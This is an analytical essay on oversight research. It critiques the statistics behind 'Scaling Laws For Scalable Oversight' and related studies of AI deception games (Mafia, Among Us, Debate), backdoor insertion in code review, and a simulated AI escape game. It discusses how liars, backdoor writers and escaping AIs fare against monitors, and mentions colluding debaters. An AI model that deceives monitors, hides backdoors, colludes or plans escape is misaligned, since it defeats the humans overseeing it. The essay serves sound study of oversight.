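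The ratings on the horizontal axis of these plots come from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site write their own requests and vote on the responses, and a statistical model of the same type as the oversight fit turns the votes into ratings. The published 95% intervals for the 14 models are narrow, at most 8 points either way, but they show only how precisely the site has measured voters' preferences, not how closely those preferences track the abilities that a Guard or a Houdini needs.

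The mix of requests on the leaderboard also affects the scale of general Elo. Suppose half of all votes concern easy requests that two models answer equally well, so each wins half of those votes, and the better model wins 90% of the rest. It then wins 70% overall, a lead of 147 points, compared with 382 on the harder requests alone. The easy requests shrink differences in general Elo by a factor of 2.6 and inflate every slope by the same factor. A slope above 1 may therefore reflect easy requests on the leaderboard as much as a game that rewards intelligence. Comparing a Guard slope with a Houdini slope is safer, because both use the same horizontal axis and a uniform change of scale cancels in their ratio.

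Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) make a more public complaint about how models get their scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they report that a handful of developers could test several variants of a model privately before release, without disclosing it, and withdraw scores they didn't like. One developer tested 27 private variants. Publishing only the best result biases the scores upward, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

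Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also rejected the claim that such testing could add 100 points or more, because that number came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

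Arena's estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their scores would have standard errors of about 6 points, and luck alone would put the best of 50 about 14 points too high. But variants usually differ, and a developer may pick the one with the friendliest tone or the most attractive formatting. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer that variant. Arena argues that any sizable boost must come from real improvement in the model, and that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is a reasonable defense of a ranking of what people like, but as a defense of a measure of general capability it assumes that the preferred model is more capable, and a more likable model may be no better at catching a liar.

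Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response did not address the point in the paper that interested him most, the selective publication of scores. He wrote that developers have an incentive to game the leaderboard if they can submit dozens of variants and keep the failures private.

In its longer reply, Arena said that when a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, it will label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to mark retired models clearly and to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants. The provisional label addresses luck in the early votes but doesn't separate style from ability.

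The effect on the fitted curves depends on how much the top model's score is inflated. If it were 11 points too high, a line drawn through the two ends of the range would understate the slope by 4%. If it were 100 points too high, the line would understate the slope by 36%. The MIT group cites the criticism and considers Arena scores a reasonably reliable but imperfect stand-in for general intelligence.

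One alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into one number by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, much as the Rasch model does for candidates and exam questions. Benchmarks mostly have right answers, so charm affects the scores less. Developers can still train toward them, and a smaller model may have results on too few of them for a precise estimate. The index also uses its own units, so a 400-point gap on Chatbot Arena can't be readily converted to it. Refitting the same domain ratings against the index would take little work, and its most useful result would be to show whether Guards' ratings still rise faster than Houdinis' in the same games.

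### Whether oversight skill follows general capability

A better index wouldn't help if oversight skill depends mainly on something else. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this with a simpler task than any of the oversight games. Several customers share one AI service, and a monitor reads a single exchange in which a user asks for personal information and the assistant supplies it. The monitor has to block the exchange if the information belongs to another customer, and otherwise approve it. No Houdini is trying to win, so the task tests only the Guard's side.

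The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean exchanges approved, which makes guessing worth 50%. Xu could calculate the best possible score in advance. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of clean and leaking exchanges, no monitor that sees one exchange can exceed

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0, the leaked value looks exactly like a legitimate one, and no amount of capability helps. That is a plateau with a proof behind it, extending over the whole range of general ability. At a distance of 1, the leaked value is of the wrong kind altogether, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and a 20-line program scores 100%.

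Xu tested nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal information. At a distance of 0 they all necessarily scored at chance. At a distance of 1 they averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. The shortfalls ranged from 30 to 49 points, with no detectable ordering by capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). Several of the stronger models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict regardless of the input.

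Nine models are too few to settle the matter. A rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.75, so the relationship could be strong in either direction, and Xu acknowledges that a sample this size could detect only large effects. The models were also well behind the frontier by the time the paper appeared in September 2026. Xu denies in the paper's title that capability explains the gap, but is more careful in the text, withdrawing an earlier claim that the gap was independent of capability and concluding that most of the shortfall has another cause.

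The evidence for another cause is stronger because it compares the same models with and without an added instruction. Xu told them to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the information requested. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average score at a distance of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. At a distance of 0, the average stayed at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after), so the instruction hadn't just revealed the answers. The remaining 16.2 points are unexplained, and Xu accepts that capability may account for them.

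A second experiment tested the effects of instructions and evidence separately. Xu used exchanges that no monitor could judge from one run. In some conditions, monitors also received a second run of the same request with a different customer's data in the system. Monitors averaged 50.5% with neither the second run nor a rule for comparing the two runs, and 50.4% when told to imagine a second run and apply the rule. They averaged 65.8% with the real second run but no rule, and 90.0% with both.

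Skill didn't carry over reliably to a similar task either. Xu repeated the test on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed), again giving monitors two runs and a rule. The average score was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini had scored in the high nineties on data leaks but was at chance on sycophancy, and a single number for general capability can't predict both results. The rule even lowered GPT-4o's score, from 99% to 89%.

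If balanced accuracy were a win rate against a fixed opponent, the instruction effect, a rise from 58.9% to 83.8%, would be a gain of about 220 Elo points. On a curve with a slope of 1, a Guard would need 220 more points of general Elo for the same improvement, and the models in the MIT study span only 274 points. The conversion is crude, and leaks of this kind are easier to describe in a prompt than the tricks of an adaptive Houdini. Still, each fitted Guard curve describes models under one set of instructions, and better instructions could shift the curve or change its slope.

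## Mafia and debate

Two of the four oversight games depend only on what the players say. In Mafia, a group tries to find the one liar among its members, and in Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after reading arguments for both. The MIT group found that the overseeing side's ratings rose with general capability in both games, while the opposing side's ratings rose more slowly in Mafia and stayed flat in Debate. Part of this pattern comes from how the games are set up, but taken at face value, it means that oversight in both games gets easier as the models on both sides improve.

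### The rules of Mafia

Each Mafia game has five villagers and one Mafia player. One model plays all five villagers, who together are the Guard, and the Mafia player is Houdini. Only the Mafia player knows everyone's role. At night, the Mafia player removes one villager. During the day, each surviving player speaks three times, in an order that changes at random, and then everyone votes on whom to remove. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia player, and the Mafia player wins if the two sides become equal in number.

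The game apparently starts at night, since the researchers' prompt for the night move covers the case in which nobody has spoken yet. The villagers then have at most two votes, one among five players and one among three, and would win about 47% of games by removing players at random. A villager win therefore measures how well a group can work out from conversation who is lying and agree on it in time.

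*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* includes a transcript of a Mafia game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash plays every role. Emma, a villager, describes how she would act if she were Mafia and asks Mary, who actually is Mafia, what she would do differently. Mary replies that the question seems designed to make any answer she gives look suspicious. Another villager accepts that as a fair concern and asks the group to look at concrete actions instead.

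Indiscriminate suspicion hurts the villagers, because each wrong vote eliminates one of them. But they also know that exactly one player is lying, whereas an overseer in practice rarely knows whether there is any deception to find.

Both sides' ratings rose roughly in a straight line with general Elo, and the villagers' line was steeper. The group concludes that gains in general intelligence improve detection more than deception. The paper's text doesn't report the numerical slopes or the number of Mafia games each pair played. If, for example, the slopes were 1.5 for villagers and 1 for the Mafia player, and a model won half its games as the villagers against its own copy, a model 100 general Elo points higher would win 57% of its games as the villagers against its own copy. With as few as ten games per pair, sampling noise would give the difference between the slopes a standard error of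 only about 0.14, although the scatter of individual models around the lines would add to that.

### Five players against one

The two slopes don't compare detection and deception on equal terms, because a better Guard model improves five players and a better Houdini model improves only one. This could steepen the villagers' line, as the last vote illustrates. Two villagers remain with the Mafia player, and if a tie doesn't remove that player, both villagers must vote correctly. If each does so independently with probability $q$, the pair succeeds with probability $q^2$. Raising $q$ from 50% to 80% multiplies each villager's odds by 4, worth 241 rating points. It raises the pair's chance of success from 25% to 64%, which multiplies the odds by 5.3, worth 291 points. The team's rating therefore rises about 20% more than the individual's. Real villagers talk before they vote, so their errors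 aren't independent and the true effect could be larger or smaller.

The villagers all share one model, and in most pairings the Mafia player runs on a different one. Villagers may therefore also be able to identify the Mafia player by its phrasing, without detecting any lie. The 14 pairings in which a model plays against a copy of itself remove this clue, so they could show whether villagers do unusually badly without it.

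### *Among Us* and the opposite result

A study from the same month reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which skill grows faster. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without being seen. When somebody reports a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss their suspicions and vote to eject someone. Crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting both impostors, and impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until the 50-time-step limit.

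The study covered 2,054 games, each with seven players chosen at random from 18 models. Each model had a Deception Elo for its games as an impostor and a Detection Elo for its games as a crewmate, both starting at 1,500 points. After each game, an impostor's rating moved by up to 32 points, depending on the result and the crewmates' average rating.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, did much better than other models as impostors. As crewmates, smaller and non-reasoning models did about as well as frontier models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore attribute the stronger models' advantage to deceiving rather than detecting. In 400 separate games between Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Phi-4, Llama did better as impostor and Phi-4 did better as crewmate.

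Some of the disagreement with Mafia probably comes from how the two studies assign players to teams. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths. An impostor 100 points better than usual then raises its team of two by 50 points, while a crewmate 100 points better raises its team of five by only 20. Because the ratings depend on team results, the same difference in individual skill produces a rating difference 2.5 times as large among impostors as among crewmates. In Mafia, all five villagers improve together, so the improvement isn't diluted by averaging.

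The studies also used different models. None of the 14 in the MIT study is a reasoning model, so its Mafia lines can't show whether reasoning training favors the liar. The games differ too. An impostor in *Among Us* can win by planning its kills well, which the rating counts as deception, while a Mafia player has little to do except talk, vote and choose victims.

### Whether winning impostors deceive anyone

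*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this last possibility by asking players what they believed. It covers 8,718 games played by 21 models in AmongUs-X, a version of *Among Us*. In some games one model played everyone, and in the rest one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors, so players on the same side always shared a model, as in Mafia. Before and after each discussion, crewmates estimated the probability that each of the other players was an impostor.

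| | Mafia | *Among Us* | AmongUs-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers per game | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Opponents per game | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Models on each side | One | Random mix | One |
| Overseers can also win by | Nothing else | Finishing tasks | Finishing tasks |
| Side that gained more | Villagers | Impostors | Crewmates, among open-weight models |

When each of 21 models played against copies of itself, crewmates became more suspicious of the impostor after hearing it speak, by an average of 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points depending on the model. Across 20 models in the mixed games, impostor ratings correlated at only 0.22 with success at lowering suspicion and 0.47 with a measure that combines survival and progress toward winning. Crewmate ratings correlated at 0.81 with accuracy in identifying impostors. Mirakhor concludes that win-based ratings capture skill at detection but not deception,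 and that greater capacity improves only detection.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. The 0.81 comes from a rating based on each model's overall win rate. Under a Bradley–Terry fit, the kind the MIT group used, the correlations were 0.44 for detection and 0.19 for deception. With 20 models, rough 95% intervals run from 0 to 0.74 and from −0.28 to 0.58, so the two could easily be equal. The measure of deception is also harsh, because a meeting brings out evidence and suspicion of the guilty player will tend to rise whatever it says. An impostor that keeps the rise to 2 points, when it would have been 10 had it stayed silent, has deceived its listeners quite well. An older experiment also conflicts with the conclusion. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023) found that stronger models became better deceivers mainly through more persuasive discussion.

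The self-play games are a better check on the Mafia result, because if the Guard slope is steeper, the overseeing side should win more often as a model playing both sides gets stronger. Among open-weight models, crewmates won 64% of games at 3–4 billion parameters, 65% at 8 billion and 83% at 26–70 billion. The rise from smallest to largest corresponds to about 180 rating points in the crewmates' favor, which agrees with the Mafia result. But excluding one weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose crewmates won only 40% of games, removes more than half of this rise. Among proprietary models, crewmates won 77% of games in both the smaller and larger tiers.

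These games also provide little evidence that reasoning favors impostors when both sides have it. Mirakhor tested three proprietary models with and without reasoning, and the impostors' win rate changed by +5, +2 and −8 percentage points. Each version played only 60 games, so changes of that size could be due to chance.

The number of opponents mattered more than any of this. In games with six players, crewmates won 92% against one impostor and 46% against two, a difference of about 460 rating points. The MIT group tested only five villagers against one Mafia player and warns that other arrangements could change the scaling. A second Mafia player would probably lower the villagers' ratings a lot, but nobody has measured its effect on the slopes.

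### The rules of debate

In the Debate game, two copies of one model, called Alice and Bob, argue for opposite answers to a question. Alice speaks first, and each sees everything said so far. After three rounds, a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. The judge is the Guard and wins by picking the right answer, which random guessing would do half the time. The debaters together are Houdini and win if the judge picks the wrong answer, even though one of them argued for the right one.

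The group took 20 questions from each of four datasets and used prompts from Kenton and colleagues. TruthfulQA has questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions like those people ask a search engine, QuALITY has questions about long texts, and PrOntoQA has artificial logic problems. The judge never sees the article a question is based on.

On TruthfulQA, the source of the main result, judges' ratings rose with general Elo while debaters' ratings stayed constant. Results on QuALITY and PrOntoQA were similar. On BoolQ, both judges' and debaters' ratings were mostly flat. As with Mafia, the text gives the direction of each trend but not its numerical slope.

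### The error from twenty questions

Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a judge picks the right answer on 14 of them, its estimated accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. The standard error for a single pair of models is about 85 rating points.

Pooling verdicts helps, but less so when they are correlated. If every pair meets once on every question, each of the 13 judges gives 260 verdicts per dataset. If these were independent, the standard error of a judge's rating would fall to about 24 points. They aren't independent, because every debater model gets the same 20 questions. An easy set of questions would raise every judge's score, so the data are more reliable for ranking the judges than for estimating their overall accuracy. To account for this, a bootstrap would need to resample whole questions rather than single verdicts.

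The debaters' flat line has a similar problem if all the judges read the same transcripts, because each debater model then has only 20 debates. With errors of 24 points per model, the 95% margin on the debaters' slope is about ±0.17. If all judges tended to react to a given transcript in the same way, the margin could approach ±0.6. Even a slope of 0.17 would add 68 points to Houdini's rating over 400 points of general Elo, enough to turn an even contest into one that the judge wins 40% of the time.

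### Why the debaters' line is flat

More data might not change the line much, because the game pits two equally capable debaters against each other. Suppose the judge's probability $p$ of picking the right answer follows

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=j+t+s_T-s_F$$

where $j$ is the judge's skill, $t$ is whatever advantage the true answer has in an argument, and $s_T$ and $s_F$ are the persuasiveness of the debaters on the true and false sides. With one model on both sides, $s_T$ and $s_F$ are equal and cancel. A more persuasive model then helps both answers by the same amount, and its rating as Houdini doesn't move.

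The cancellation need not be exact, so the flat line is somewhat informative. Houdini's rating would rise if stronger models improved faster at defending falsehoods than truths. It would fall if they got better at exposing an opponent's errors, because the truth would then be easier to defend. The flat line means that neither effect was large on these questions.

Earlier experiments suggest a slight fall. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues reached the conclusion in the title, which matches the modest gain that Kenton and colleagues found. Both results are consistent with the MIT data, where a modest decline would fit within the margin of error. The MIT study compares a much larger set of judges on the same questions. However, none of its judges or debaters learned from the outcomes, and Kenton and colleagues caution that such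 tests give no direct evidence about debate as a training method, which was a main reason for proposing it.

### Whether the debaters are an adversary

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the flat line an expected result of debate's adversarial nature, but also promising, because it suggests that a specialized overseer could stay effective against extremely persuasive agents. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a judge may stay effective against a persuasive liar when an equally persuasive opponent argues for the truth. If the line really is flat, Houdini's capability would not affect the prediction, and the same judge would do as well against a system 1,000 points above it as against its equal.

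Debate is more dangerous when the debater on the false side is stronger than the one on the true side. By the formula above, a judge that is right 76% of the time when the debaters are equal would be right only 50% of the time if the false side were 200 rating points more persuasive. The MIT group could have measured this by assigning the two sides to different models. With 13 models, this would have required 169 pairs of debaters instead of 13, and a separate rating for arguing each side.

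Debate is designed for equally capable debaters, and an organization with one very capable system can always run a second copy to argue against the first. But the second copy only helps if it really tries to win. The MIT researchers told their debaters which side to take and assumed they would argue it faithfully, though they acknowledge that advanced agents might instead collude to deceive the judge. The second debater is least reliable when it is a copy of an untrusted system, because the two copies have the same goals.

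Overseers also often hear only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. It reports that three groups, including Khan's and Kenton's, found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. A Houdini rating based only on consultancies where the model defends a wrong answer would measure persuasion with no opponent to counter it, and that rating could well rise with capability.

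A commenter raised the same doubt in a LessWrong discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about a form of debate in which the critic chooses its own position. The commenter objected that without an adversarial setting, such work is "just playing around with scaffolding methods". Someone replied and conceded that the debates weren't adversarial.

### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

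Another way to score an oversight method is to measure whether it rewards honesty. The preprint version of Sudhir and colleagues' *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) defines the agent score difference as an agent's reward for arguing for the true answer minus its reward for arguing for the false one. The reward depends on the probability the judge assigns to the agent's answer after hearing the argument.

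Suppose that a judge in consultancy ends up 80% confident in the true answer when the consultant defends it, and 60% confident in the false answer when the consultant defends that. If the consultant is honest half the time, the judge gives the truth an average probability of 60%. If it is honest nine times out of ten, the average rises to 76%, although neither the judge nor the method has improved. Judge accuracy therefore depends on a guess about how often the system will lie. The agent score difference is the same in both cases because it compares the 80% directly with the 60%.

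For a debate between copies of one model, the measure adds little to an Elo rating. If the judge gives the true answer probability $p$, the debater arguing for it gets credit for $p$ and the other for $1-p$. With a logarithmic reward, the difference is $\log[p/(1-p)]$, the same log-odds that the Elo formula converts into a rating difference. The two approaches differ in consultancy, where the answers don't compete in the same conversation and a persuasive system may gain from arguing for either the true answer or a false one.

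### What stronger judges are better at

The rising line for judges may reflect prior knowledge rather than skill at judging, which would be a simpler explanation, because a more capable model is more likely to know the answer before the debate starts. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and its questions are about widely discussed misconceptions. The MIT paper reports no baseline in which the judges answer the same questions without a debate, so it can't show how much they learned from the arguments and how much they already knew.

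Later work treats this as a central problem. Researchers have continued to study debate's limits, including Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for judges' prior beliefs, because their accuracy after a debate may just reflect what they already knew. If the finding in its title holds for the MIT judges, all of which were AI models, their ratings would mostly reflect prior knowledge. That knowledge would still be useful to an overseer, but only on questions it could have answered alone, where it needs debate least.

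QuALITY is the best counterexample in the MIT data. Its questions depend on a text the judge can't see, so general knowledge should help less, yet judges' ratings still rose with capability. This fits the benefit Kenton and colleagues found on tasks of this kind. Stronger judges may be better at weighing quotations and rebuttals here. PrOntoQA is less informative because a capable judge can solve a logic problem for itself.

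BoolQ's flat lines are hard to interpret without the judges' accuracy figures. The lines would be flat if nearly all the judges were right or if nearly all were guessing, and these two explanations have opposite implications for oversight. With 20 questions, a single wrong answer in the dataset's key would lower every well-informed judge's accuracy by five percentage points and could hide a modest slope. An appendix to the MIT paper describes the trends as similar across datasets, but the main text rightly treats BoolQ as an exception. Running the same 20 questions without debaters would take only 260 more answers and would show which explanation is right.

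## Code review and simulated escape

Houdini wins Mafia and Debate by what it says. Backdoor Code and Wargames are closer to the work that people worry about handing to capable systems. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program and the Guard reviews it. In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from the company that built it. In the MIT group's fits, better models help Houdini more than the Guard in Backdoor Code, but help the Guard more in Wargames. Much of the Backdoor Code result may come from the scoring rules, and much of the Wargames result may come from the model that decides the winner.

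### The rules of Backdoor Code

The group adapted the game from work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on how to review program edits by potentially untrustworthy models. Each game starts with a correct Python solution to one of 225 competition-level problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises. Houdini alters the solution, and wins if the result meets three conditions:

1. The altered program passes the problem's original tests, which Houdini can't see.
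2. It gives a different output from the original on one input, which Houdini has to supply.
3. The Guard doesn't flag it.

An entry that meets the first two conditions is a working backdoor. Houdini gets up to five attempts per problem to produce one, and if they all fail, the Guard wins without reviewing any code. Otherwise the Guard reads the problem description and the altered program with its comments removed, then gives five separate verdicts, and the majority verdict counts.

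Voting exaggerates the Guard's existing tendency. If the verdicts are independent, a Guard that flags a given program 80% of the time will flag it in 94% of votes, and one that flags it 40% of the time will flag it in only 32%.

### Better programmers, equally visible backdoors

Houdinis' ratings rose steeply with general Elo, while Guards' ratings barely rose. Even the strongest Houdinis did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards, so the Guards started with a large advantage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the slopes a concerning pattern, in which smarter attackers benefit substantially from their intelligence.

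Stronger Houdinis did better only because they produced working backdoors more often. They did not get a larger share of those backdoors past the Guard, so their steep slope measures programming skill.

Programming skill alone can change a Houdini's rating a lot. Suppose a Guard misses 60% of working backdoors, whoever writes them. A Houdini that produces a working backdoor for 10% of the problems wins 6% of its games, while one that does so for 50% wins 30%. The second Houdini's rating is about 330 points higher, although its backdoors are just as easy to spot.

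The same arithmetic may explain why strong Houdinis stopped near 50%. The vertical scale of the group's chart of working backdoors is marked up to 120 problems, which suggests that the best models succeeded on not much more than half of the 225. A model that fails on nearly half the problems can't win much more than half its games, even against a Guard that never notices anything. (The chart also includes a fifteenth model, Qwen Plus, which is missing from the paper's list and may account for the group's count of 15.)

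Counting Houdini's failed attempts as Guard wins also flattens the Guard slope. Suppose Houdini produces working backdoors for 30% of the problems, and one Guard catches 10% of those backdoors while another catches 40%. If only working backdoors counted, the second Guard would rate 311 Elo points higher. In the actual game, the second Guard wins 82% of the time and the first wins 73%, a difference of only 91 points. Guards may have seemed to gain so little from general capability partly because they won so many games in which Houdini never produced a working backdoor.

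A company measuring how often sabotage succeeds could reasonably count these games as oversight successes, because a program that fails its tests never goes into use and an alteration that changes nothing does no harm. But these games aren't evidence that the Guard is good at review, since the tests stopped some of the sabotage and the rest failed because Houdini programmed poorly. A rating that combines these two factors with the Guard's skill can't predict what happens once Houdini programs well enough to produce a working backdoor every time.

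The chart behind the finding about concealment shows results against only one Guard, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Weak Houdinis also produced fewer working backdoors, so the estimates of how often those backdoors escaped notice are less precise. If one model had 20 working backdoors and another had 110, and about half of each set got through, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their rates would be about 24 percentage points, although a trend across all the models would be easier to detect. Weak and strong models may also succeed on different problems. A weak model probably succeeds mostly on easy ones, so a fair comparison would use only problems on which both models succeeded.

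The backdoors were also simple. The group acknowledges that most of the successful ones would be obvious to a human reviewer, because the APPS tests are thorough and leave room only for small, targeted changes. Every program was a single file, whereas an attack on a real project could be spread over several. A few backdoors still did well, including one by ChatGPT-4o that only three Guards caught. With more room to hide a flaw, skill at concealment might begin to matter, which would change what the Houdini slope measures.

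### False alarms

Guards in Backdoor Code were instructed to let legitimate code pass, but in the procedure described they reviewed only altered programs, and the paper doesn't mention a separate test on clean code. A Guard that flagged everything would therefore win every game.

The rating consequently combines two separate qualities, the ability to tell altered code from clean code and the readiness to flag anything at all. Here are two invented Guards that differ in both:

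| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Altered programs flagged | 90% | 80% |
| Clean programs flagged | 60% | 5% |
| Rating difference on altered programs | +141 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 87.5% |
| Flags per real backdoor found, if 1 program in 1,000 has one | 667 | 63 |

Guard A scores well ahead of Guard B in the game, although Guard B is a much better reviewer. The difference matters in use because backdoors are rare in ordinary work, so nearly all flags are false alarms unless the false alarm rate is very low (last row). If 666 of every 667 warnings are false alarms, a team will soon stop reading them or switch the reviewer off.

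Differences in how readily Guards flag programs can also distort the slope. If weak Guards flag 80% of altered programs and 60% of clean ones, while strong Guards flag 80% and 5%, the line for Guards is flat even though the strong ones are far better at review. A rising line, on the other hand, could just mean that stronger models flag more programs, whether altered or clean. This is a realistic concern because several of the stronger models in Xu's test of data-leak monitors gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read.

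Fixing this would take little extra work because the group already has a clean solution to each of the 225 problems. Collecting five verdicts on each solution from each of the 14 Guards would take 15,750 more judgments. The group could then compare Guards at the same false alarm rate, or show each Guard equal numbers of clean and altered programs, so a Guard that flagged everything would be right only half the time.

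The lie-detector study by Hollinsworth and colleagues controls for how strict the overseer is. It reports results at fixed true positive rates (the share of deceptive responses the detector catches). At a 99% true positive rate, undetected deception fell from 34% among 1-billion-parameter models to 14% at 405 billion. Because the true positive rate is fixed, a detector that flags responses too readily can't be mistaken for a better one, and its errors show up in the false positive rate.

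The harm from a false alarm depends on how the flagged response is handled. In one version of the lie-detector method, flagged responses go to a trusted expert, who can clear the honest ones. The other version, as Hollinsworth and colleagues describe it, rejects every flagged response and gives it a negative reward. The two versions differ only in their treatment of false positives, and dropping the expert produced no statistically significant increase in deception. This suggests that developers could avoid the expense of the expert, but the result wouldn't carry over to a detector that often flags honest answers, since training without the expert would then teach the model not to give honest answers.

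Reviewers of real code mostly see ordinary work. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes a model that reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to a shared program) at OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, which suggests that false alarms are tolerable there. That figure doesn't account for problems the reviewer missed, since developers can't react to them, whereas the Guard rating doesn't account for false alarms. The reviewer did considerably better with access to the whole codebase than when it saw only the proposed change. A Guard in Backdoor Code receives the altered program without the original, so it can't see what changed, and its rating might rise a good deal if it could.

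### The rules of Wargames

Wargames is a new game that the MIT group based on military simulations. It is set at OpenMind, a fictional company close to building an AI with human-like general ability. Houdini plays the company's main AI, which wants to escape, and the Guard plays the AI that monitors it. A third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, acts as the narrator and decides what happens.

The game lasts five rounds, each representing a month. Houdini and the Guard each send the narrator a list of five actions. The narrator combines the two plans into an account of the month, then gives each player a summary limited to what that player would know. After the fifth round, the narrator says whether the AI system escaped. Houdini wins if it did, and the Guard wins if it didn't.

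The 50 games per pairing add up to 8,450. Houdini's overall escape rates were high, but the group warns against drawing conclusions from them.

Wargames also has a version of the false alarm problem. In the scenario, the monitor is supposed to prevent an escape while allowing research to continue, but the score covers only escape. A monitor's score would not drop if it imposed so many restrictions that the company could do no useful work with its AI system.

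### A Houdini line that may or may not rise

Guards' ratings in Wargames rose with general Elo. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls Houdini's rating mostly constant, but the same group's LessWrong summary of the paper reports that both sides improved, with slower growth for Houdini and a much cleaner fit for the Guard. An earlier version of the paper also said "mostly constant", so the difference doesn't seem to come from new data.

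Both descriptions could fit a shallow line with a lot of scatter. If individual Houdinis are typically 50 points off the line, the 95% margin on its slope is almost ±0.4. A slope of 0.4 would give a Houdini 160 more points for every 400 points of general Elo, enough to cut the Guard's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 28%. "Mostly constant" is a fair description of such data, but predicting from the line requires its slope and margin of error.

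The group limited the players to five actions and told the narrator to be strict, hoping that this would make Houdini's rating rise with general capability. The changes made no significant difference, and the published results include them. The flat line is somewhat more credible because it persisted despite these changes. The attempt also shows how much freedom a designer has, since the study would have reported a rising line for the same 13 models if one of the changes had worked.

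One explanation the group offers is that all the models try similar strategies. It had Gemini 2.5 identify Houdini's general strategies in 100 of the narrator's summaries, combined the results into eight categories, and found that the models had similar profiles. If every model can produce the same kinds of plan, a stronger model has little advantage. But this evidence comes from the narrator's summaries, and having one narrator retell every plan would make the plans look more alike than they were.

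### One model as narrator, referee and witness

The narrator has far more influence than a referee who applies fixed rules, because it writes each month's events, chooses what the players learn, and at the end judges the story it wrote.

The rules require the narrator to follow the players' plans and add nothing, but it sometimes adds material of its own. In about 12% of the transcripts, it introduces a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma. The group traced the name to what seems to be a character on a chat site. A recurring character doesn't necessarily favor either side, but it shows that the outcome depends partly on what this particular model tends to write.

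A more serious possibility is that the narrator favors models from its own family. Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges prefer models similar to themselves, and three of the four highest-rated models in this game are, like the narrator, Gemini models. If the narrator's preference were worth 50 points to each of the four Gemini players, it would add about 0.1 to the slope. An effect of that size could produce the Guard's rise only if the rise is small, but it matters when Houdini's line is nearly flat.

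The narrator's own ability may also limit the ratings, because a plan gets no extra credit for cleverness the narrator can't recognize. This can't explain a line that is flat over the whole range, since only ChatGPT-4o-latest outranked the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Chatbot Arena. But it is a good reason not to extend the line to much stronger Houdinis, because a weak model would again be judging a strong one's work, which is the problem the game was meant to study.

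A second narrator would help settle these questions. The easiest check would be to ask another model for a final verdict on each of the 8,450 existing transcripts. But the first narrator also wrote the events in those transcripts, so a proper test would need new games with a different narrator throughout. If the slopes stayed the same, they would be much better evidence about the players.

### Role-play and action

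Even with a perfect narrator, Wargames would only measure how well models write plans. The group says that role-playing an escape is significantly different from escaping. In the game, an action succeeds when the narrator accepts its description. A real system would have to carry out the action, and notice and recover from any problems, without alerting anyone. Stronger models might have a large advantage in those steps that a written plan can't reveal, so the Houdini line could be steep in practice even if it is flat in Wargames.

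The Guard can also announce a new safeguard and have it in place by the next month, while a real monitor needs people to approve and build it. A model's Houdini rating also depends on its willingness to play a villain, and a model that holds back will get a low rating whatever its ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped out of the game because it refused to play, and nobody has measured how much the other models held back.

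Backdoor Code is better grounded than Wargames in this respect, because the altered programs run and tests decide two of the three conditions for a Houdini win. The outcome in Wargames depends entirely on one model's assessment of a text.

### What a good oversight game would look like

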